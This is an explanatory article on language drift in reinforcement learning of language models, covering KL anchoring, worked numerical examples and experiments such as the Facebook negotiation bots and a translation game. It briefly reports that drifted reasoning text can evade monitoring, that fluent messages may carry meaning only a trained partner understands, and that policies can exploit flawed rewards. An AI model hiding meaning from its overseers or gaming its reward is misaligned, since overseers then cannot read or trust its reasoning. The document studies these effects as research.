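# Language drift and degenerate text when reinforcement learning is not anchored to a pretrained model

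## How reinforcement learning changes a pretrained language model

In language drift, a language model's text moves away from human usage during reinforcement learning. A model that began with ordinary English may start to drop articles, give words nonstandard meanings or switch languages mid-sentence. In bad cases, it produces degenerate text, which is repetitive, ungrammatical or meaningless but still earns reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, language switching and too many special characters among the signs that a training run has gone wrong.

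Researchers first studied drift in small agents that played communication games. The subject is current again because developers now train large models that write long reasoning texts, but reward only the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes growing signs of drift in those reasoning texts and warns that illegible reasoning makes a model harder to monitor. Drift also bears on the wider question of whether many small reinforcement learning updates can lead a model to behavior that its starting version would almost never have produced.

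### Training by imitation

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It builds a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole text $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of those steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

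A three-token reply whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 therefore has a probability of 0.04.

Pretraining sets these probabilities by imitation. The model receives passages of mostly human text, and each update raises the probability of the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a smaller set of example texts, such as good answers to questions. In both stages the loss is the average negative log-probability of the examples, so it falls only when the examples become more probable. If a model began to slide into a private code during SFT, its loss would rise immediately, because the code is not in the data. Sullivan and Koller prove a version of this, showing that drift under SFT has a finite upper limit because the data come from one fixed distribution.

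Reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by pretraining or SFT. This starting model is also called the prior or the reference model.

### Training by score

During reinforcement learning, the model, now called the policy, writes several texts of its own instead of copying existing text. A scorer grades them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The scorer may be a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons of texts), a program that checks the answer to a math problem, or a second agent that either acts correctly on a message or doesn't. Lambert writes that this loop of writing, scoring and updating often repeats for thousands or millions of batches.

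The methods that dominate this work are policy gradient methods, and the oldest of them is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After the policy has written a text $y$ and received a reward $r$, its parameters $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable. The step size is $\alpha$, and $b$ is a baseline, typically the average reward. Suppose the policy attempts a math problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the update weights the right answer by +0.75 and each wrong answer by −0.25.

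Williams proved that such updates, on average, climb the gradient of expected reward. The key is the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of an expectation into an average over sampled texts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The baseline $b$ makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, provided that $b$ does not depend on the text being scored. The formula needs only a number for each text and never differentiates the reward, so almost anything can serve as the scorer, including one that has no information about language.

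Two descendants of REINFORCE recur in the literature on drift. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to move a sampled action's probability more than a set fraction (20 percent, say) away from its value under the policy that produced the sample. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), keeps this limit, known as clipping, but takes its baseline from the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt, so it does not need a second network trained to predict rewards. PPO's clipping limits change relative to the recent policy in each round of updates, so it does not by itself keep the policy near the starting model.

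GRPO and the simple form of REINFORCE assign one number to a whole text. If the single right answer in the example above contained a garbled clause, the update would make that clause more probable along with the arithmetic. Over many samples these accidental effects cancel, as long as garbled clauses are no more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Even when they cancel, no part of the update corrects the clause toward good English.

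### What the objective leaves out

These methods maximize expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. This objective has no term for grammar, the usual meanings of words or resemblance to human writing unless a developer adds one. A reward model's score reflects some human preferences because the model learned from comparisons people made, but this helps only to the extent that the score is accurate for the texts the policy comes to write.

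Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimal policy under this objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several texts if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still write only the single best text.

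Ties are the normal case when the reward is a check of the final answer. Every text that ends in the right answer scores 1. Sullivan and Koller write the expected reward for such training as the probability of the correct answer $y$, summed over every chain of thought $z$ (the reasoning text before the answer) that could precede it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

A clear derivation and a string of junk count equally in the objective if they are equally likely to end in the right answer.

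Real training runs stop well short of the optimum. They also begin from a model that writes human-like text, and they learn only from texts that the policy itself samples, so the starting model has some influence on the outcome even when the objective doesn't include it. The main dispute is over how strong that influence is. Developers who do not want to rely on it add an anchor, meaning any part of training that keeps the policy near the starting model or near human text. The usual anchor is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for texts that the policy has made more probable than the starting model did. This penalty is no longer universal. In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi among the 2026 model families trained without one.

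### KL divergence and its two directions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{start}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{policy}}\big[\ln \text{policy}(y) - \ln \text{start}(y)\big]$$

Log-ratios computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. A text with a log-ratio of 1 nat is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. An average of 0.05 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens.

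In a simple example, the only possible tokens are "yes" and "oui". The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and reinforcement learning has moved the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. The log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.99), or −0.68, for "yes" and ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.91, for "oui". Their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is KL(policy || start), which comes to 1.61 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(start || policy), inverts the ratios and weights their logs by the starting model's probabilities. It is only 0.64 nats, because the starting model gives a probability of just 0.01 to "oui", the token with the largest log-ratio in magnitude.

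In the reverse case, the starting model gives "yes" and "yeah" equal probability, while the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The two KL values swap, so KL(policy || start) is now 0.64 nats and KL(start || policy) is 1.61 nats. If the policy's probability of "yeah" falls to zero, KL(policy || start) rises only to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(start || policy) becomes infinite.

A penalty on KL(policy || start), which textbooks call "reverse KL", discourages the policy from writing text that the starting model would not write. A penalty on KL(start || policy), or "forward KL", discourages it from ceasing to write text that the starting model would. Training code mostly uses reverse KL because the policy is already producing samples, so the code only has to score each one under both models and subtract. Lambert adds that practitioners watch this number during a run, since a very large value usually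 means a bug or a broken model.

The choice of direction affects what counts as drift. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as KL(human language || policy), which is the second direction with human language in place of the starting model. They note that it can't be computed because the distribution of human language is unknown, and they use it for proofs. Their definition is also broader than the everyday meaning of "drift". A policy that answered every question in flawless English, but always in the same few phrases, would have drifted far by this definition because it would no longer produce most of what people write.

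### Three kinds of drift and how to measure them

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the starting model, but not what has changed. A policy that has learned to solve equations the starting model usually got wrong will have a nonzero KL divergence from it, but may still write good English. The most useful way to classify changes in the language itself is as structural, semantic or pragmatic drift. This division comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), in which a speaker was trained to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could identify it.

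Suppose the target picture shows a dog asleep on a red sofa, and the other picture shows an empty red sofa.

- **Structural drift** is loss of fluency and grammar. The speaker writes "dog dog sofa red red".
- **Semantic drift** is loss of literal meaning. The speaker writes "a kettle is asleep on the sofa", having come to use "kettle" for dogs.
- **Pragmatic drift** is a gap between what the speaker's message conveys to its trained partner and what it conveys to a person. The speaker writes "there is a red sofa", which is good English and true of both pictures. The partner has learned in training that this sentence goes with the dog. A person can only guess.

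*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) instead lists "functional" drift as the third category, where language leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another.

Structural drift is the easiest kind to measure. A separate language model, trained on ordinary text and kept out of the reinforcement learning, assigns a probability to each message, and a falling log-probability indicates worse English. The method works on any text, but it does not measure meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives the example of a speaker that is supposed to convey two elephants and a lion. The sentence "democracy is a political system" would easily pass as good English, even though it is unrelated to the animals.

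To check a message's meaning, researchers need something to compare it with. Lazaridou and colleagues used a language model that also takes the target picture as input, and they counted the words and three-word sequences a message shared with human captions. Lu and colleagues gave the message to an image-retrieval model and recorded how often it found the right picture among twenty. Where a correct text exists, researchers can use BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human reference. Lee and colleagues designed their experiment so that BLEU could measure drift directly. One agent translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. The dataset also held a human English version of every sentence, so drift in the first agent's English showed up as a fall in its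 BLEU score.

BLEU combines structure and meaning in one score, and message length distorts it. The first agent in that experiment had no incentive to end its sentences and tended to repeat a token over and over, which lowers BLEU regardless of other changes in the language. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each English message at the length of its French source.

None of these scores reliably detects pragmatic drift, because the message can still be fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues propose estimating it by subtracting the speaker's success rate with human listeners from its success rate with its trained partner. This requires people and a task in which a listener can visibly succeed or fail. Reasoning text seldom comes with a reference version for computing BLEU or a listener who has to choose a picture, so a reader of a chain of thought may have no simple way to tell whether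 a fluent sentence still means what it appears to mean.

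## How small updates add up to text the starting model would almost never write

Picking the best of many samples from a fixed model and training a policy on its own samples both favor texts that score well, but only training changes the distribution that later texts are drawn from. A text with a probability of one in a billion under a fixed model has that probability on the first draw and on the millionth. During training, if a rare feature raises the score in one batch, the next batch contains more of it. A few of the new texts then contain the feature two or three times, which hardly any text did before, and the next update can make such texts more likely.

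### A worked example with 20 tokens

Suppose the starting model writes a text of 20 tokens, and each token has a probability of 0.001 of being an odd one, such as a stray symbol, regardless of what came before it. The probability that all 20 tokens are odd is $0.001^{20}$, or $10^{-60}$. Suppose also that a flawed reward gives a small bonus for each odd token.

A first batch of 1,000 texts contains 20,000 tokens, of which about 20 are odd. Nearly all of them stand alone in otherwise ordinary texts. Those texts score slightly above average, so the update makes odd tokens more probable. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every update multiply the odds of an odd token, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. After $k$ updates the odds are

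$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\,e^{0.1k}$$

| Updates | Probability of an odd token | Average odd tokens per text | Probability of the all-odd text | KL(policy \|\| start), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | $10^{-60}$ | 0 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.2 | about $10^{-40}$ | 0.3 |
| 46 | 0.09 | 1.8 | about $10^{-21}$ | 6.5 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 10 | about $10^{-6}$ | 55 |
| 92 | 0.91 | 18 | 0.15 | 119 |
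| 115 | 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.82 | 136 |

Someone reading the samples would notice little during the first 23 updates, because about four texts in five would still contain no odd token. Over those updates, the probability of the all-odd text grows by a factor of about $10^{20}$, although no such text has appeared. With 1,000 texts per update, the first one would appear around update 77, when about two-thirds of all tokens are already odd. The policy can get this far without sampling the all-odd text by chance because it only has to produce single odd tokens, and every batch contains some.

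Theorists call this kind of update "multiplicative weights", and *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) analyzes PPO in those terms. It bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and the part of the bound that depends on the starting policy shrinks toward zero as updates accumulate. The example behaves similarly. If the odd token had started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the all-odd text would have started at $10^{-120}$, but the odd token would have reached a probability of one half after 138 updates instead of 69. This assumes the updates still receive a signal, but in practice only about one batch in 50 would contain an odd token at first, so learning would be much slower.

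The constant factor also overstates how fast odd tokens spread early on. A plain gradient step changes the log odds in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is tiny while odd tokens are rare. If its largest step multiplied the odds by $e^{0.1}$, plain gradient ascent would still reach the last row of the table, but it would need about 2,800 updates.

### Limits on each update do not limit the total

By the end of the example the policy is about 136 nats from the starting model, or 6.8 nats for each of the 20 tokens. The individual updates are tiny by comparison. When an update changes the log-odds by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\delta^2$ per token. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is never more than 0.00125 nats per token, or 0.025 nats for the whole text. Added up over all 115 updates and 20 tokens, the divergences between successive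 policies come to

$$20 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times (0.99 - 0.001) \approx 1 \text{ nat}$$

The divergences of the individual updates add up to much less than the divergence between the starting model and the final policy because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If someone takes ten one-meter steps in a straight line, the squares of the steps add up to 10, but the square of the whole distance is 100. If a developer halved the step size in the example and doubled the number of updates, the small divergences would add up to half a nat, but the policy would still end up 136 nats from the starting model.

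PPO's clipping does not prevent this. Every update in the example changes a token's probability by less than the usual limit of 20 percent. In Schulman and colleagues' algorithm, the updated policy becomes the reference for the next round, so the limit applies to each round's change and not to the total. An odd token whose probability rose by the full 20 percent each round would go from 0.001 to 0.85 in 37 rounds. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with noisy rewards, clipping has no effect when the steps are small enough. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cautions that clipping does not enforce a hard bound on KL divergence.

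Trust region methods directly limit the KL divergence between successive policies, but they too measure it from the latest policy. Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that aims for a set KL divergence at each update. Their smallest target, on simulated robots with small networks, was 0.003 nats per action, more than twice the largest step per token in the example.

Measurements on language models show the same kind of accumulation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3-style policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against reward models. Without a KL penalty, the distance from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. They add that PPO's limit on each update greatly slows this growth. Such limits therefore reduce how far a run of a given length moves from the starting model,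 but they don't cap the total distance.

### Partial reward is the condition

The policy in the example can learn to write all-odd text only because the reward includes a bonus for each odd token. If the reward were given only for a complete all-odd text, the best text would be the same, but the policy would have nothing to learn from. A run with a million updates and a million texts per update would draw $10^{12}$ texts, and the expected number of all-odd texts among them would be $10^{-48}$. Every text would score 0, so the average would also be 0. The factor $(r - b)$ in the policy gradient would then be 0 for every sample, and the policy would not change.

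Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, ran into this barrier with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and it never produced a correct path. All four reinforcement learning methods they tried ended with a success rate of zero. Two of these methods were supposed to give credit for intermediate steps, but they calculate that credit from how often attempts that continue from a step succeed, and no attempt succeeded.

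The same algorithm did solve the task once Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. A policy can therefore learn the parts of a behavior on one set of prompts and combine them on another. Adding graphs with only two branches did not help with the ten-branch task, because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, ran an experiment close to the 20-token example. They trained several models to write one exact movie quotation. When the reward was all or nothing, the result depended heavily on how often the model wrote the quotation to begin with:

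- Qwen2-7B rose from 3.5 percent to 99.9 percent.
- Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.3 percent to only 0.7 percent.
- Qwen3-8B, which never wrote it in 10,000 samples, stayed at zero.

They then gave one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, partial reward based on how few edits would turn its text into the quotation. It rose from about 0.5 percent to nearly 50 percent, compared with 10 percent under the all-or-nothing reward.

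Partial credit made a similar difference on a competition math problem. A 7-billion-parameter model that at first answered correctly about 4 percent of the time reached 10 percent when training rewarded only the answer, and 92 percent when it also rewarded five intermediate results. Clay and colleagues also tested a version they had first trained to avoid the correct answer. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer in the final test.

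These experiments support the mechanism, but the successful runs began with behavior that appeared at least once in a few hundred samples, far more often than text with a starting probability of $10^{-60}$ would. The researchers also designed the partial rewards to lead to the target, while an accidental flaw in a reward may lead only part of the way.

Partial reward can even stall training at partly correct outputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this can happen when a model is much more likely to write them than fully correct ones. In the 20-token example, suppose any text with at least one odd token earns half a point and the all-odd text earns a full point. By the time the odd token has a probability of 0.3, more than 99.9 percent of texts earn the half point. The all-odd text still has a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, so nearly every text in a batch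 gets the same score. Small updates can carry a policy all the way only if, at every stage, some texts within reach of its current samples score higher than the rest.

### How far best-of-n sampling can go

Best-of-n sampling makes a useful comparison because it selects for reward without training. It draws $n$ texts from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its distance from that model has a simple formula. Give each text a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the model's texts that score lower. A single random text has a uniformly distributed rank, while the best of $n$ has a rank with density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between those two distributions is

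$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even with endless draws, best-of-n can at most always choose the better output, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting model. The formula is nearly exact when every text is so improbable that the $n$ draws are unlikely to contain the same text twice.

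In best-of-n sampling, distance from the starting model grows only logarithmically with the number of draws. A thousand draws give at most 5.9 nats, and the 60,000 draws in the largest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues give about 10. Reaching 136 nats would take at least about $10^{59}$ draws. The most heavily optimized summarizer in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reached about 250 nats, which would take about $10^{109}$ draws.

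In the 20-token example, the best of a trillion draws from the starting model would typically contain five odd tokens. After 115 updates of 1,000 texts each, or 115,000 texts in all, the trained policy writes nearly 20. The reason, which Gao and colleagues also give, is that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy that the previous step produced.

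A policy can be 136 nats from its starting model and still write the kind of text that the starting model could easily produce, so the distance alone does not show that finding such text would take $10^{59}$ samples. If the tokens of a 2,720-token answer shift by an average of 0.05 nats each, the total is 136 nats, but the answer may read as ordinary prose with a slightly different style. A policy that always gives the same fluent 98-token reply is also 136 nats away if the starting model gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.25, yet anyone could get a reply of that kind from the starting model with a single draw. Any particular long text is improbable, so the relevant probability is that of the whole class of similar texts. That probability was tiny in the 20-token example, where the starting model writes a text with ten or more odd tokens only about twice in $10^{25}$ draws.

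Reinforcement learning also changes the model in ways that don't raise the reward. Lambert notes that PPO moves much farther from the starting model than best-of-n does, as measured by KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs a larger KL divergence for the same gain in reward. They point out that changes unrelated to the reward can add to the KL divergence without raising the score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two different methods have optimized.

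### A trained policy beyond the reach of sampling

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared training and sampling more directly in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The model read a book excerpt and continued it for 24 tokens. The reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. Because this reward was a known function, Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the form of the best possible policy at each distance from the starting model. They estimated that policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the starting model and giving more weight to those with higher scores.

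They plotted this estimate alongside the rewards of policies they had trained with PPO. Where both were available, the trained policies earned less reward than the optimum after two million training texts, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not compute the estimate at larger distances because it would have needed too many samples. The trained policies did reach those distances, and their rewards kept rising.

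The estimate has an upper limit because reweighting can only favor texts already in the sample. If all the weight falls on one text out of $N$, the estimated distance is $\ln N$, so a million samples cannot represent more than 13.8 nats. The result therefore confirms, in a real language model, that training can keep increasing reward at distances where sampling from the starting model is no longer practical. The figure plots only reward and distance, so it does not show how strange the text became. The model was also tiny by current standards, and its reward was a classifier score that varied with every continuation, a much denser signal than the right-or-wrong checks now common in training reasoning models.

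### Two drivers of drift

In the 20-token example, strange text gets a higher reward. The same happens with a reward model that has a blind spot, or with any automatic score that some kind of nonsense can raise. Ziegler and colleagues write that their sentiment reward would have led to incoherent continuations if they had not penalized distance from the starting model. In such cases each update pushes the model further toward strange text, because strange text scores well.

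Drift can also happen when the reward does not depend on how the text is worded. Suppose a policy writes "so" and "thus" equally often in its reasoning, and its answers are correct equally often with either word. In any batch, one of them, say "thus", will appear in slightly more correct answers by chance, and the update will make it more probable. The next batch may reverse the change or add to it. These chance changes average out across many runs, but within a single run nothing pulls the policy back to an even split.

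Chance moves the log-odds much more slowly than a steady bonus does. If each update shifts them by 0.1 in a random direction, the typical distance after $k$ updates is $0.1\sqrt{k}$. After 100 updates that is 1, compared with 10 for a bonus that always pushes the same way. The odd token in the example needed 69 updates to go from one in a thousand to one half. Chance would typically take about 4,800 updates to produce a change that large, and the change would be as likely to go in the opposite direction. But a long reasoning text contains many such choices, and all of them can drift at once. Once a wording has almost disappeared from the samples, updates also have few chances to bring it back, so an accidental convention can become fixed.

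*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives equations for a policy that chooses among a few actions with noisy rewards. The pull toward the better action is proportional to the learning rate, while the noise terms are proportional to its square. If all actions have the same average reward, only the noise terms remain. Taking twice as many steps of half the size therefore reduces chance drift, but does not stop a policy from following a reward that favors odd text.

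Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models on random rewards to test the effect of noise when nothing counteracts it. With 10,000 varied prompts, the policies became less and less certain about their next token. The SFT version's scores on math, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed around step 400. With only 100 math prompts, the model instead became slightly more certain. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 86 to about 32 percent, while its other scores barely changed. Random rewards are an extreme case, because a working answer check still penalizes a policy that loses the ability to reach correct answers, though it doesn't penalize changes in the wording of the reasoning.

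The updates themselves can also be destructive. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a method that puts very large negative weights on failed attempts, their model began to repeat the same characters, even though its success rate was zero throughout and the repetition earned no reward.

Repeating a training run is one way to tell whether odd text comes from the reward or from chance. If the reward favors a particular kind of odd text, every run should drift toward it, while conventions that arise by chance should differ from run to run. Sullivan and Koller, who set aside gibberish that exploits a flawed reward, report such differences between runs that shared the same starting model and data and rewarded only correct answers. Correcting the reward would remove the first kind of drift but not the second, which can occur even when the answer check is perfect.

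## Drift when two agents are trained together in negotiation, reference and translation games

When one agent writes a message and another acts on it, even a perfect check of the outcome leaves the choice of words open. Suppose a speaker sees one of $M$ equally likely pictures and sends a word, and a listener has to pick out the picture. Let $S(w \mid m)$ be the probability that the speaker sends word $w$ for picture $m$, and $L(m \mid w)$ the probability that the listener picks $m$ after reading $w$. Their success rate is

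$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_w S(w \mid m)\,L(m \mid w)$$

If both agents swap "dog" and "cat", so that the speaker writes "cat" for dogs and the listener reads "cat" as dog, the terms of the sum change order but the total stays the same. The same is true of any other reshuffling of the vocabulary. With 64 pictures and 64 words, the English code is just one of about $10^{89}$ that get a perfect score. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, traces this point to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a signal in such a game means whatever the two players have settled on.

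### How speaker and listener adapt to each other

A pair that has already learned English starts from a code that works, so it is less obvious why training should move it anywhere. Much of the movement comes from the listener's learning. A listener that adapts fully to its speaker reads words by Bayes' rule, which for equally likely pictures is

$$L(m \mid w) = \frac{S(w \mid m)}{\sum_{m'} S(w \mid m')}$$

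Suppose the speaker writes "child" for 98 percent of the pictures of children and "punk" for the other 2 percent, and never writes "punk" for anything else. The adapted listener then takes "punk" to mean a child with probability 1, however rare the word is. If the speaker also writes "child" for some pictures of teenagers, "punk" is more reliable and earns more reward. "Punk" can gradually replace "child" without any drop in success.

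A listener that doesn't learn would keep interpreting "punk" as before. It would often pick the wrong picture, and the updates would make the speaker less likely to write the word. The speaker could still exploit a fixed listener's mistakes, but the listener's interpretation of words would not change.

### Agents that never learned a human language

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested what kind of code the reward produces on its own. Their agents were small recurrent networks that started with random weights and meaningless symbols. The game had 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four shapes and four styles. An answerer saw the object, and a questioner had to find out two of its attributes, such as color and shape, in two rounds. Each agent sent one symbol per round. Both agents received 1 point if the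 questioner named both values correctly and lost 10 points otherwise. Kottur and colleagues trained the pair with REINFORCE on 80 percent of the objects and tested it on the rest.

In every version of the game, the agents learned to solve the task perfectly for the training objects, but they used very different codes. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a codebook in which a pair of symbols identified the whole object. The pair "14, 31" meant a red filled triangle, and so did "40, 1". The codebook had no entries for new objects, and the questioner named both attributes correctly for only 25.6 percent of them.

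Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three question symbols, enough for one per attribute, and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per value. The agents did not assign the symbols this way. The meaning of an answer symbol in the second round depended on the first answer. Success on new objects rose to only 38.5 percent.

A readable code appeared only after Kottur and colleagues imposed two further restrictions. They limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Since it could no longer tell the rounds apart, it had to use each symbol the same way in both. When the questioner asked about color, for example, "1" always meant blue. The pair now solved 74.4 percent of the new cases.

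These agents started without a human language, so their codes are not examples of drift. But the experiment does show that the training reward did not favor a readable code, even though one was available and would have scored just as well.

### The Facebook negotiation bots

The best-known case of drift comes from a project at Facebook and Georgia Tech. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own values for the items and could not see the other's. Its reward was the total value of the items it got, up to 10 points, but both agents got zero if they recorded different deals. They therefore competed over the items, but both benefited from understanding each other.

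Lewis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, with layers of at most 256 units, to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then used REINFORCE to train one agent as it negotiated with another. They found that updating both agents led the agents away from human language, though they mention this only briefly and give no measurements. They therefore kept the partner fixed after its imitation training. As a second anchor, they followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one supervised update on the human dialogues.

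With both precautions, the language changed only slightly. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on human-written messages. It rose from 5.47 to 5.86, so the average log-probability fell by about 0.07 nats per token. They add that this need not be a loss of quality, because an agent with a different bargaining strategy will also say different things.

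Even with a fixed partner, the agent learned habits that worked only against that partner. It averaged 7.1 points to the partner's 4.2, whereas two imitation-trained agents playing each other had scored about 5.5 each. Against people it averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0, and it closed fewer deals than the imitation-trained agent did. One reason was that it kept rephrasing the same demand, which often made the simulated partner give in but tended to make people walk away.

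Many press reports instead suggested that Facebook had ended the experiment out of fear. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) recalls the Telegraph's headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) reproduced part of the exchange that prompted the coverage. One bot wrote "i can i i everything else", and the other replied that balls "have zero to me to me to me", repeating the last two words several more times.

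Facebook had explained in its own announcement of the research that the researchers held the second model fixed because, when they updated both, the agents developed their own language for negotiating. According to Kahn, the researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with humans, and a private language was useless for that. They went ahead with agents that wrote English, and most of the people who negotiated with them online did not realize that they were talking to a bot.

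Kahn also writes that the bots arrived at their shorthand because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. That may be true of some phrases, such as a string of repeated "i"s, which Kahn reads as telling the partner that the speaker wanted three items. But the drift can be explained more simply, without efficiency. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said at the time that the reward included nothing for writing the way a normal person would, WTOP reported. When both agents can change, the code may drift whether or not it becomes more efficient.

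The story returned in February 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI bots, appeared to ask for private channels. Kahn points out that the weights of those agents' models no longer changed. No reward was reshaping their language, so their posts were not drift. The posts more likely echoed science fiction and other human writing in the training data.

### Translation from French to German through English

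Lee and colleagues used a translation game to measure how far the language of two learning agents moves, which Lewis and colleagues had not done. They tested one pair of small models, each with a single recurrent layer of 256 units. The models first learned from translated TED talks, one from French to English and the other from English to German. Lee and colleagues then trained the two together on captions for about 30,000 photographs.

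The French–English agent learned with REINFORCE. Its reward was the log-probability that its partner gave to the correct German caption after reading the English message:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English message})$$

The partner learned at the same time, by supervised training on the first agent's messages and the correct German. It could therefore adapt to whatever the first agent wrote. Lee and colleagues also used the German score to decide when to stop training, so nothing in the procedure checked the English.

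The table gives the BLEU scores. Results for jointly trained pairs are averages over three runs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the English–German agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with image grounding only | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, with a Wikipedia language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
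| Both learn, with that language model and image grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without a constraint, the German score rose by about 8 points, while the English score fell by more than half. Message length was capped, so longer messages can't explain the fall. With the first agent frozen, the German score still made about three-quarters of that gain, because much of it came from the second agent adjusting to captions after being trained on TED talks. Training the first agent as well added the remaining 2 points, but the English score fell by nearly 15 points.

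Unconstrained training led the pair to a code that was both harder for people to understand and worse for translation. Every constrained version in the table produced better German than the unconstrained one.

One French caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The unconstrained agent translated it into English as "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". Its partner turned this into a fluent German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. The German mentioned a man, although the English had no word for one, and replaced the jacket with a shirt. Perhaps "teaching" had come to mean "man", or the partner defaulted to "man" because captions often describe men.

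The unconstrained agent often omitted small grammatical markers. When a human translation contained a period or the word "to", the agent reproduced it only 22 to 36 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agent could neglect syntax because it mainly had to convey content. Its word frequencies also became flatter, with common words appearing less often than in English, and it repeated itself more within each message. The training objective included a bonus for random word choice to encourage exploration, which may have contributed to the flattening.

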